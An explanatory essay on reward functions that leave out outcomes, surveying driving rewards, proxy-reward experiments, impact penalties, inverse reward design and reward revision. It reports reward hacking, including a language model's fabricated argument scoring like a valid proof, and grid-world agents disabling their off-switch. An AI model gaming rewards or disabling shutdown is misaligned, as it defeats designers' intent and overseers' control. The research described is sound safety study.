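Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Of the 10 reward functions they studied closely, 9 allowed the calculation, and 7 of those 9 gave the crash the higher return. (One of the seven comes from a racing video game, where a crash matters less.)

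Six of these seven reward functions penalise collisions, either directly or when a crash ends the run, but the penalties are too small. In a reward function for driving through a roundabout, the crashing car earns 601.5 points and the parked car earns −50. The collision subtracts 10 points, and it would have to subtract more than 661.5 to reverse the order. So the test revealed a wrong weight in six cases and a missing collision term only in the racing game.

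For CARLA, the crash scores 501 points and staying parked scores 0, but these figures depend on how collision damage is measured, which is uncertain. Knox and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1, so the worst crash subtracts only 0.00002 points. Dosovitskiy and colleagues don't state a scale. They may have used one that runs much higher, since they suggest that their car seldom hit pedestrians because of the "large negative reward" for doing so. Even so, the damage reading would have to exceed 25 million for the crash to score lower than staying parked.

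The two reward functions that passed the test also weight collisions lightly. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car would have to crash before each reward function scored driving below staying parked. For the stricter of the two, from LeTS-Drive, the threshold is about one collision per kilometre. They roughly estimate that drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 crash about 2,000 times less often. Designers have a reason to keep the penalty low, since a heavy one may teach an agent that still drives badly not to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

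To find an omission, the designer compares two trajectories that differ in one outcome and match in all the others. If the returns differ by too little, the outcome has too small a weight. If the returns are exactly equal even though people clearly prefer one trajectory, the outcome has a total weight of zero. For example, two CARLA drives that differ only in collision damage have different returns, but two that differ only in fuel use have equal returns.

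The two drives must match in every outcome except fuel. If they also differed in travel time, that difference alone could make their returns unequal, and the designer would wrongly conclude that the reward depends on fuel. Real drives rarely match this closely, but a designer can create a matching pair by taking a recorded drive and changing only the fuel reading.

Knox and colleagues considered measuring progress as the fraction of the route completed, but they found that this gives two different services the same score. One car always stops exactly halfway, and another completes half of its trips and doesn't start the others. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use a service that cancels half the time than one that always leaves them halfway to work. The attribute misses this difference because it doesn't measure how bad it is to be stranded.

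Language models can also produce pairs of outputs that differ in quality but get the same reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If the reward for a maths problem depends only on the final answer, a correct answer gets the same reward whether it came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess, so the quality of the reasoning is a missing attribute.

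Choosing the pairs is difficult, because a designer who has never thought about fuel won't compare two drives that differ in fuel. The inventory helps, since each item on it suggests a pair. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) starts from the user's mistaken beliefs about the agent. On this account, a person chooses a reward by imagining how the agent will respond, and the reward fails when the real agent can do things the person didn't imagine. The paper proposes algorithms that use these possible misunderstandings to choose questions for the user. This is a sensible way to find attributes missing from the designer's own list, since people often leave out an outcome because they don't expect the agent to affect it.

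### Adding up each term over a whole drive

A reward term can fail to measure the outcome it is named after. Designers can check by adding up the term over an entire trajectory and seeing what the total depends on.

The CARLA reward at each step is

r = 1 × (metres of progress) + 0.05 × (change in speed) − 0.00002 × (change in collision damage) − 2 × (change in sidewalk overlap) − 2 × (change in opposite-lane overlap)

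Speed is in kilometres per hour, and each overlap is the fraction of the car that is over the sidewalk or the opposite lane. Suppose the car drives fully onto the sidewalk, stays there for two more steps, and returns to the road.

| Step | Overlap before | Overlap after | Reward from the sidewalk term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| **Total** | | | **0** |

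The car loses two points when it mounts the sidewalk and gets them back when it leaves. It would get them back after two hours as well. If sₜ is the overlap at step t, the changes add up to

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_T − s_T₋₁) = s_T − s₀

The reward function has a sidewalk term, but when that term is summed over the whole drive, everything between the first and last values cancels. The sum measures only whether the car ends on the sidewalk, so time spent on the sidewalk is a missing attribute. Neither Dosovitskiy and colleagues nor Knox and colleagues draw this conclusion, but it follows from the formula.

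The other change terms cancel in the same way. The speed term adds up to 0.05 times the difference between the final and initial speeds, so the car gets three points for arriving at 60 kilometres per hour instead of coming to a stop, and nothing for a shorter trip. Two cars get equal returns if they each travel one kilometre and finish on the road at the same speed without hitting anything, even if one takes a minute and stays in its lane while the other takes five minutes and spends four of them on the sidewalk. Cancellation does no harm to the collision term, because damage never reverses and the changes therefore add up to the total damage.

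Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted time on the sidewalk against their cars when they evaluated them. They recorded a violation whenever more than 30 per cent of the car was over the sidewalk, and a new violation for every two seconds it stayed there, so ten seconds counted as five violations. This shows that the intended weight on time on the sidewalk wasn't zero, which the reward function alone couldn't show.

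Driving on the sidewalk carries a small net penalty only because discounting makes the later refund worth less than the initial deduction. *CARLA*'s first author told Knox and colleagues that the discount factor was probably 0.99. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as in other work with the simulator, a refund that arrives after ten seconds is worth only 0.73 points at the moment the car mounts the sidewalk. The car then loses 1.27 points for those ten seconds, about as much as it earns for 1.3 metres of progress. The loss never exceeds two points, however long the car stays on the sidewalk.

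The trained car often drove on the sidewalk. In traffic, in the town where it had trained, it averaged 0.75 kilometres between sidewalk violations, compared with 12.9 for a car that had learned by imitating human and automated drivers and 18.3 for one with a conventional rule-based planner. But the reward may not be the cause, because the car also hit a static object every 0.42 kilometres, even though a collision carried a penalty and ended its training run. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that it performed poorly because reinforcement learning is brittle, a realistic simulator makes an extensive search for good training settings infeasible, and urban driving is harder than most tasks researchers had tried with reinforcement learning.

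A designer can prevent the cancellation by penalising the overlap at every step instead of the change in overlap. CIRL, a 2018 system trained in the same simulator, does this. According to Knox and colleagues, its reward function subtracts 100 points for every tenth of a second the car spends on the sidewalk, or 10,000 points for ten seconds.

Adding up a term can also expose an omission when the term doesn't measure a change. The racing game's simplest reward function gives the car points equal to its speed in every frame. A slower car earns less per frame but needs more frames to finish the lap. Without discounting, a 9.87-kilometre lap earns 1,065,960 points at any speed by Knox and colleagues' formula, so the reward leaves out lap time. Discounting makes a faster lap worth more because the points arrive sooner.

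This check works only on terms already in the reward function, so designers can't use it to discover that a fuel term is missing. It also requires an exact formula, with the units, step length and conditions that end a run, and publications often leave some of these out.

### Watching trained agents

An agent's behavior may reveal a missing attribute that the designer's calculations did not. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiding agents learned to run away from the seekers endlessly because the reward had no penalty for leaving the play area. The designers could see the problem as soon as they watched a game.

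Knox and colleagues suggest a way to check whether the reward is responsible for a bad habit. The designer takes a trajectory in which the habit appears, changes it as little as possible to remove the habit, and compares the returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward encourages the habit. If the returns are equal, the habit doesn't affect the return, which points to a missing attribute.

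Designers can find a missing attribute by watching an agent only if its bad habit appears while they watch. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether some flaws appear only in more capable agents. They used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for these tasks and paired each with a "true" reward that represented what the designer wanted. They trained agents on the proxies, varying the size of the neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude depending on the task, and scored the agents on the true rewards.

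With five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of these cases, agents behaved acceptably below a certain network size but abruptly switched to a different strategy above it. In one traffic task, the proxy rewarded the average speed of all cars, while the true reward depended on the average commute. Small networks let cars merge onto a highway, which slowed traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because most cars were already on the highway, but left the people on the ramp stuck. A designer who tested only small networks would not have seen this problem.

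In the COVID task, the true reward covered public health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions, but the proxy left out the political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill. This kept both infections and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy reward was high. But strict rules are unpopular when hospitals look quiet, and the true reward therefore fell suddenly.

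In the diabetes task, the proxy reward measured the patient's health risk but left out money, while the true reward was the expected cost of hospital visits and insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk further by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks gave so much extra insulin that their treatment cost more overall.

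In these experiments, proxies that left out or replaced an outcome led to a decline more often than proxies that gave it the wrong weight. Four of the nine proxies measured the right outcomes with the wrong weights, and one of them led to a decline. The other five either measured something different from the true reward or measured the right thing in only part of the environment, and four of them led to a decline. However, nine examples that the researchers built themselves can't establish a general rate.

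Like larger networks, longer training and more information can expose a flaw. In Riverraid, a proxy that gave smooth flying too little weight did not lower the true reward as the networks grew. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer, its true reward rose at first and then fell. In the COVID task, agents that received more test results earned about the same proxy reward and a slightly lower true reward. A designer therefore has to watch agents that are as large, as well informed and as thoroughly trained as the ones that will be used.

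Measuring the correlation between the proxy and the true reward also provided little protection. Pan and colleagues calculated it over 30 runs for each agent and found it strongly positive in most cases, even where optimising the proxy had lowered the true reward. The correlation was also higher for agents in the first 1 per cent of training than for trained agents, so an early check would have been more reassuring than a late one.

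Pan and colleagues could see every decline in the true reward because they had written its formula. They also tried to detect bad agents without the formula, since a designer with a missing attribute doesn't have one. Their methods compared each agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that people had already approved. On the COVID task, with the proxy that omitted political cost, one method gave a bad agent a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one 88 per cent of the time. Two others did so 45 and 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The best method for COVID dropped to 57 per cent on one of the traffic tasks. These detectors can show that an agent behaves unusually, but someone still has to work out which outcome it is neglecting.

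### A missing answer format

A language model's failure shows how hard it can be to trace bad behaviour to a missing attribute. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with reinforcement learning on a mix of maths, programming, translation and conversation. They compared several sources of reward, including three *reward models*, which are neural networks that score the quality of an answer.

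The mixture contained two sets of maths problems with different instructions. The language model Qwen3-8B had to put four hash signs before its final answer for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and put the answer in a box for Hendrycks-Math, a harder set. It scored 31.99 per cent on GSM8K before training and 0.00 after training with any of the three reward models.

The model could still do maths. Its score on Hendrycks-Math rose from 19.8 per cent to 35.8, 67.0 and 72.6 per cent with the three reward models. Feng and colleagues read the model's answers and found that it had begun to put them in a box on both test sets, so the GSM8K grader marked them all wrong.

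A plausible explanation is that the reward models left out format. If they gave an answer the same score in either format, training would not have corrected the wrong one. The same language model reached 95.30 per cent on GSM8K with a reward that checked for the correct number by rule, and 91.96 per cent when GPT-5 scored the answers. The GPT-5 result shows that a reward can respond to format without a programmed rule.

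But an omission doesn't explain why the format changed. Four hash signs take no more effort than a box, so the two formats don't compete for resources, and a reward that ignored format would have given the model no reason to switch. Habits from one set of problems may have spread to the other, since a single network learns both. Or the reward models may have scored the box slightly higher, in which case format had a weight with the wrong sign instead of no weight. A designer could distinguish these explanations by giving the reward models pairs of answers that differ only in format, but Feng and colleagues report no such test. They also didn't run the most direct experiment, adding a format check to one of the reward models and changing nothing else.

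Results from a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B, make the explanation less certain. Its GSM8K score fell from 60.50 per cent to 11.30, 1.21 and 16.15 per cent with the three reward models, but it also fell to 42.38 per cent with the rule-based reward. That reward did check for the right number, so at least part of Llama's decline probably had another cause.

Feng and colleagues come closer to isolating an omission when they remove parts of their own system, RLAR, which chooses a scoring tool for each question. Some of the tools are programs that check answers, and others are reward models that the system finds online. Without the programs, performance on GSM8K and on programming problems dropped significantly. The reward models were essential for conversation and translation. These results fit the idea that an outcome suffers when the reward stops measuring it. But removing a whole family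 of tools isn't the same as setting one weight to zero, because the system can still score those questions with the remaining tools.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Most designers who see an agent misbehave change the reward and train again, which Knox and colleagues call *trial-and-error reward design*. All eight author teams who described their process wrote a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the attributes by hand until the agent drove satisfactorily.

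Tuning does find some omissions. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suggest that the designers had probably noticed any and tuned them away. But tuning can remove the bad behaviour without repairing the reward. Suppose a car is rewarded for short trips and penalised for collisions, and it brakes harshly. The designer halves the weight on travel time. Collisions now matter more relative to time, so the car leaves more space in traffic and brakes more gently. The designer is satisfied, but the reward still gives no weight to jolts. On an empty road, with nothing to hit, the car will accelerate as hard as before.

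The designer has fitted the reward to one test. Knox and colleagues warn that its effects in other settings are unknown, and that designers probably train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for tuning. In Riverraid, the agent improved on the true reward before it got worse, so a reward that looks right after a short trial may have been tested only during the improvement. Tuning with one learning algorithm also biases any later comparison with others, because the reward suits that algorithm better.

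Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. A designer may tune reward shaping if it is separate from the reward that measures outcomes. A designer may also change the main reward after an agent's behaviour has revealed something about what the designer wants. In the braking example, the designer would then leave the weight on time unchanged, add a term for jolts, and set that term's weight by how much travel time the passenger would give up for a smoother ride.

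## Repairing a reward function that omits something

Once a designer knows what the reward leaves out, the obvious repair is to add a term for it. The designer must then decide how to measure the outcome and how much weight to give it. Both decisions are fairly easy for jolts. Knox and colleagues tried to define three other attributes for a self-driving car (progress, legality and passenger experience) and had difficulty with all three.

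### Choosing a measure

For progress, they began with the share of the route that the car covers in each step:

progress = (distance left before the step − distance left after it) / length of the whole route

The steps of a completed trip add up to 1. (The published formula reverses the subtraction, which would make the total −1.) This measure gives the same average, 0.5, to a car that always stops halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest.

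Knox and colleagues suggest measuring how useful each drop-off point is to the passenger, which they expect to be lowest far from both the start and the destination. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying at home 0, and a stop halfway −0.5. The first car then averages −0.5 and the second still averages 0.5, which puts them in the right order. But the −0.5 depends on the passenger's plans. A stop halfway to the pharmacy is much worse for someone who urgently needs medicine than for someone who wants a snack, and the car usually can't tell which passenger it has. The new measure may also be harder to learn from, since a car that can't yet finish a trip now loses points by setting off.

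An attribute for legality could use the penalties that the law already attaches to offences, but these include fines, hours in court and sometimes time in jail, with no obvious way to convert them to a common unit. They also leave out the burden that an offence places on other people, including the police and the courts. Adding that burden could duplicate part of a collision term. Someone would also have to encode the traffic laws of every region. And if the attribute counts only the penalties that the car incurs, the car can improve its score by speeding where there are no cameras.

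To measure passenger experience, the designer could ask for a rating after each ride, but ratings are biased and a survey after every trip would be a nuisance. Knox and colleagues wonder whether passengers' later behavior, such as using the service again, would be a better measure. However, that signal may arrive weeks later, and it also depends on the fare. They leave open exactly what the attribute should measure.

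### Expressing every attribute in money

Even a good measure needs a weight, and minutes are hard to weigh against jolts or fines. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every attribute in money. The return would then be the expected change in net profit, added up over everyone the drive affects. Designers already use monetary rewards for stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had optimised one for driving.

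Official values already exist for some outcomes that seem impossible to price. Government agencies use a *value of statistical life* to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million for 2020. At that value, a manoeuvre that adds a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone would subtract about 12 cents from the return.

The terms no longer need separate weights because the prices do the same job. This can expose a bad weight. The designer in the earlier table of terms and outcomes wanted to subtract 4 points for a litre of fuel. If a litre costs $1, each point is worth 25 cents, and the other intended weights imply these prices:

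| Outcome | Intended weight | Implied price |
|---|---|---|
| Litre of fuel | −4 | $1.00 |
| Minute of travel | −1 | $0.25 |
| Jolt | −2 | $0.50 |
| Collision | −1000 | $250 |

Twenty-five cents a minute is $15 an hour, which is plausible. But the collision penalty of 1,000, which looked large only because it had no unit, comes to $250. That might not pay for a new bumper, let alone an injury.

Knox and colleagues suggest valuing outcomes that nobody buys or sells by asking what people would pay. Rich people can pay more, so a reward built this way may value a wealthy passenger's minute above a poor pedestrian's. Adding up everyone's profit also hides who gains and who loses. A $10 saving for the taxi company cancels $10 of noise and pollution for residents along the route, even if nobody compensates them. The weights also have to change when prices do. For changing fuel prices, Knox and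 colleagues point to *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which can leave the weights unset until after training.

### Penalising change in general

A designer can only price outcomes that are already on the list. For the rest, Amodei and colleagues suggested an *impact penalty*, a term that discourages the agent from changing its surroundings in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

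r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the ordinary reward, s′ is a *baseline* state, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The weight has to be high enough that the agent will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it, but low enough that the agent will still break eggs when asked for an omelette.

The simplest choice for d is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Once it has broken one vase, it can't, so breaking 99 more adds nothing to the penalty. *Relative reachability* instead looks at all the states the agent might want to reach later:

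d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y, lower the more steps it needs, and 0 if it can't reach y. |S| is the number of states. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability, ignoring any gains.

The penalty under this measure grows with the damage, but less than one might expect. Suppose a room contains 100 vases, each either intact or broken, and ignore the number of steps, so that R is either 0 or 1. Breaking one vase rules out half of all possible arrangements, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking ten gives 0.999. The penalty for breaking all 100 is only about twice the penalty for breaking one. (This calculation follows from the formula but isn't in the paper.) Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that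 people value, which could help, but someone would have to specify those states.

The baseline matters as much as the measure. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent loses points for changes that people make, and it may try to prevent those changes. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent using relative reachability with this baseline took the sushi off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it.

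Using what would have happened if the agent had never acted as the baseline removes that problem but creates another. In a second grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

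The best baseline in these tests was what would happen if the agent did nothing for just the latest step. The agent is then penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. To account for delayed effects, such as a vase that will fall later, the calculation must also include later steps. Even this baseline fails for a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, and spilling coffee in a car that is about to crash makes no difference, so the penalty would ignore the spill.

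Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. That is a reasonable way to compare penalties, but a designer who has left out an attribute doesn't have that hidden measure, so the results don't show how well anyone could set λ in practice.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

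Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. It penalises any action that changes how well the agent could do on them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

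Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return the agent could expect on auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what the designer wants. A broken machine makes many different goals harder to achieve, so the damage should affect Qᵢ even when the rewards are random. In the small grid worlds where Turner and colleagues tested the method, five random reward functions were enough.

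The absolute value is there to penalize gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that is about to shut down can pursue no goals, so disabling its off-switch greatly increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would allow that, and in one of the grid worlds the agents with such a penalty did disable the switch. An agent that was penalized for both gains and losses, and planned nine steps ahead, left the switch on.

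*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later tried the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow, move and die on a large grid. The agent earned points for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The reward left out the green cells, which the agent could easily destroy on its way. The paper measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the agent.

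The experiment used a single auxiliary reward function. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The table compares the trained agent with one that used the same learning algorithm but no penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
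| Create grey cells, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

These results are good for a penalty that contains no information about green cells, but they are uneven, and the agents were tested in the same environments they had trained in. When Turner and colleagues trained agents on more environments, side effects tended to increase, though they stayed below those of the agent without a penalty. Agents with a cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting state, protected the green cells better in two of the tasks where nothing appeared at random. In the task with random yellow cells, however, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

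### When the penalty discourages useful change

A designer rarely objects to change itself. An impact penalty is a rule of thumb for avoiding harm, and Knox and colleagues warn that it shares potential problems with reward shaping. Both add something to the reward that the designer doesn't want for its own sake, so both can change which behaviour is best. In the table of terms and outcomes, the row for an impact penalty has an entry in almost every column. The penalty gives some weight to fuel and vases, but it also changes the outcome weights that the designer had already got right.

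Attainable utility preservation penalises a robot about as much for mending a conveyor belt as for breaking it, because mending the belt makes many goals easier to achieve. Krakovna and colleagues note this drawback of penalising gains. Relative reachability lets the robot mend the belt, but it also lets it disable its off-switch.

A penalty can stop useful work altogether, as it did in the grid worlds. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run. After that the agent could pursue no auxiliary goals, so every Qᵢ fell to zero, the penalty equalled the scale, and finishing earned a total reward of 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when λ was high enough.

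The penalty may also have helped in ways unrelated to safety. In two of the SafeLife tasks, the agent earned more reward with the penalty than without it. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty acted as reward shaping and made the task easier to learn. If so, the extra reward is partly specific to these tasks, and a designer can't count on it elsewhere.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address the choice of λ. Their method leaves the reward alone and works when the agent is already in use. At each step the agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default, and several *overseers* score each one. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a safety rule or anything else that produces a number. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of the default. The system then picks the action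 with the highest value after subtracting λ times the penalty, observes whether harm resulted, and adjusts:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η × (ℓₜ − α)

The loss ℓₜ is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95, and each harmless step lowers it by 0.05. Nineteen harmless steps therefore cancel one harmful step, which makes 1 harmful step in 20, the 5 per cent target. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss stays at or below α, whatever situations the agent meets, as long as a high enough λ eventually prevents the harm. In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games that tracks ethical violations, the observed rates were close to the targets.

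That condition is hard to meet. The default action has to be safe, and doing nothing isn't safe for a car on a winding road. The overseers' scores also have to reflect the harm, because an action that every overseer scores the same as the default gets no penalty, however high λ becomes. Finally, somebody has to measure the loss at every step. The method can therefore find a suitable λ for harms that people monitor, but it can't protect an outcome that affects neither the overseers' scores nor the loss.

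### Treating the written reward as evidence

Impact penalties don't depend on how the designer came to write the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from that process. A designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there. In the paper's example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She never thinks of lava, because her training environment contains none. When the robot later meets lava, it drives in because the reward doesn't penalize it.

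The method treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and it has four steps.

1. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment if it followed the written reward. Call the resulting attribute totals φ: so many cells of dirt, so many of grass, and no lava.
2. It assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that produces good behaviour in training. If her intended weights are w, the probability that she writes this particular reward is proportional to exp(β × w·φ). Here w·φ is the return of the training behaviour under the intended weights, and β says how good Alice is at writing rewards.
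3. It reverses the inference with Bayes' rule: P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w). P(w) is how plausible the weights were beforehand. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so that weights don't look likely merely because they give every behaviour a high score.
4. It draws a sample of weights from this distribution and plans a route that does well even under the worst of them.

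Since training contains no lava, the lava weight is always multiplied by zero in φ and in Z(w). The written reward therefore provides no evidence about this weight, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

Suppose each cell of dirt subtracts 1 point and the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. The direct route crosses four cells of dirt and two of lava, and a detour crosses ten cells of dirt. The written reward gives lava no weight, so a robot that follows it literally scores the direct route −4 and the detour −10, and drives through the lava. Averaging the three possible weights also gives zero and leads to the same choice. A cautious robot compares the routes by their worst case, which is −24 for the direct route and −10 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

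An agent that plans for the worst case would take the same detour if the strange material were gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be the key to using this uncertainty well.

The researchers tested the method in a grid world where lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps and none of the training maps. In the easier version, the robot had a lava sensor, so the attribute existed and only its weight was in doubt. In the harder version, each kind of terrain produced a noisy pattern of 50 numbers, and no attribute stood for lava. The robot still drove into lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. The task became much harder when the reward relied on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and targets, because it sometimes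 mistook lava for a target. The researchers generated all the rewards themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the method assumes.

That assumption limits which omissions the method can repair. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method takes the written reward to be correct for the training environment. Lava was absent from training, but a car burns fuel on every training drive. If the designer leaves fuel use out of the reward and the car learns to accelerate hard, the method treats the wasteful driving as evidence that the designer doesn't mind wasting fuel. The method therefore helps with outcomes that never came up in training but can make matters worse when the designer overlooked one that did.

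Two 2018 papers extend the approach. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them as separate evidence about the intended reward. If one of those environments contains lava, the designer has a chance to notice it. The 2017 paper assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known attributes, whereas *Active Inverse Reward Design* requires only a starting distribution over possible rewards that a computer can approximately update. In either case, the inference can't find the right reward if the possibilities include nothing close to it.

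### Revising the reward while the agent is running

People can also correct a reward after the agent has started work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this with the same model as their recommender system, whose reward includes ad revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and well-being. They again assume the condition under which omissions are certain to be harmful if optimisation continues. They also assume that utility and the resource constraint are smooth, that utility is concave, and that the constraint is convex. Roughly, the last two assumptions mean that each further increase in an attribute adds less benefit and takes more resources.

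Under their Proposition 2, any gain in reward is an equal gain in utility if two conditions hold. The agent must leave every omitted attribute exactly where it was, and the reward must value the included attributes as the designer would with the omitted ones at those levels. If the recommender keeps diversity and well-being at their starting level of 6, it stops at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), where utility is 19.5 out of a possible 20. The designer gets most of the benefit with no risk, but the agent has to hold constant attributes that nobody has listed for it. Impact penalties are meant to approximate this by limiting change to everything.

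The next results assume that people can replace the reward or switch the agent off at regular intervals. By Proposition 3, this does not guarantee any gain if the agent may behave in the worst possible way. Such an agent could increase the reward by raising revenue by 0.01 while lowering diversity by 100, before anyone could react. The best result people can guarantee is no gain, which they get by switching the agent off immediately.

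Theorem 3 gets a better result by assuming that the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as needed to raise an included one. The designer should then reward the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resources. As long as the state stays close enough to where it started, any increase in this reward also increases utility. When the recommender starts, sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.08 for the other two, so the designer was right to reward revenue and engagement at first, but wrong to keep rewarding them after the system reached (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal.

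The designer therefore has to update the reward before the system moves too far. Proposition 4 formalises this by limiting the agent's speed so that it can't leave the safe neighbourhood between two revisions. A recommender that goes from (5, 5, 5, 5) to (7, 7, 1, 1) before anyone checks has already lost everything it gained. The agent also must not interfere with the revisions, which is one reason to penalise it for disabling its off-switch.

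Theorem 3 guarantees improvement, though not the best result, when there is a clear gap in sensitivity between the rewarded attributes and the rest. Suppose the recommender starts at (2, 2, 2, 9) and the designer can reward only two attributes at a time. The first three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so the theorem does not apply. Whichever two of them the designer picks, the agent may take resources from the one left out instead of from well-being, which has plenty to spare.

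Proposition 5 solves this by combining both ideas. At each revision, the designer rewards the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the agent holds all the others fixed. The agent then moves resources from where they do little good to where they do more. If it finishes each trade before the next revision, the example goes as follows:

| Revision | Attributes in the reward | State afterwards | Utility |
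|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | (2, 2, 2, 9) | 15 |
| 1 | Revenue, well-being | (6.78, 2, 2, 6.78) | 17.6 |
| 2 | Revenue, engagement | (5, 5, 2, 6.78) | 18.8 |
| 3 | Diversity, well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to the best possible utility if the agent can hold the other attributes fixed and people revise the reward in time. These are the assumptions behind both approaches, and they describe each as a complex challenge in practice. The numbers in the table are illustrative and don't come from their paper.

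The procedure also requires the designer to know a great deal, because choosing the right pair means comparing the sensitivities of all four attributes at every revision. Well-being has to enter the reward twice, although the designer originally left it out because it was so hard to measure. The procedure works for someone who knows every outcome that matters but can reward only a few at a time, so it won't help a designer who has forgotten about fuel.

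## How measuring an outcome twice changes the agent's choices

A designer who discovers an omission usually adds a term, which may measure something an existing term already measures. Knox and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with two penalties, one for collisions and one for the cost of repairing the car. A crash that dents the car's own bumper incurs both. Both penalties are still needed, because the collision penalty also covers harm to people and to other people's property, and the repair penalty also covers wear from rough driving.

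Suppose the designer measures all three outcomes in the same unit and wants each unit to count once. The table of terms and outcomes then looks like this:

| Term | Weight | Crash damage to the car itself | Harm to others | Wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Repair penalty | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total weight** | | **−2** | **−1** | **−1** |
| Weight the designer intended | | −1 | −1 | −1 |

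Suppose a lorry pulls out and the car can't stop in time. The car can either hit a barrier, which wrecks its front end and leaves the road authority with a small bill, or swerve and scrape another car. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Damage to the car itself | Harm to others | Cost, own damage counted once | Cost, own damage counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the barrier | 20 | 5 | 25 | 45 |
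| Scrape the other car | 6 | 22 | 28 | 34 |

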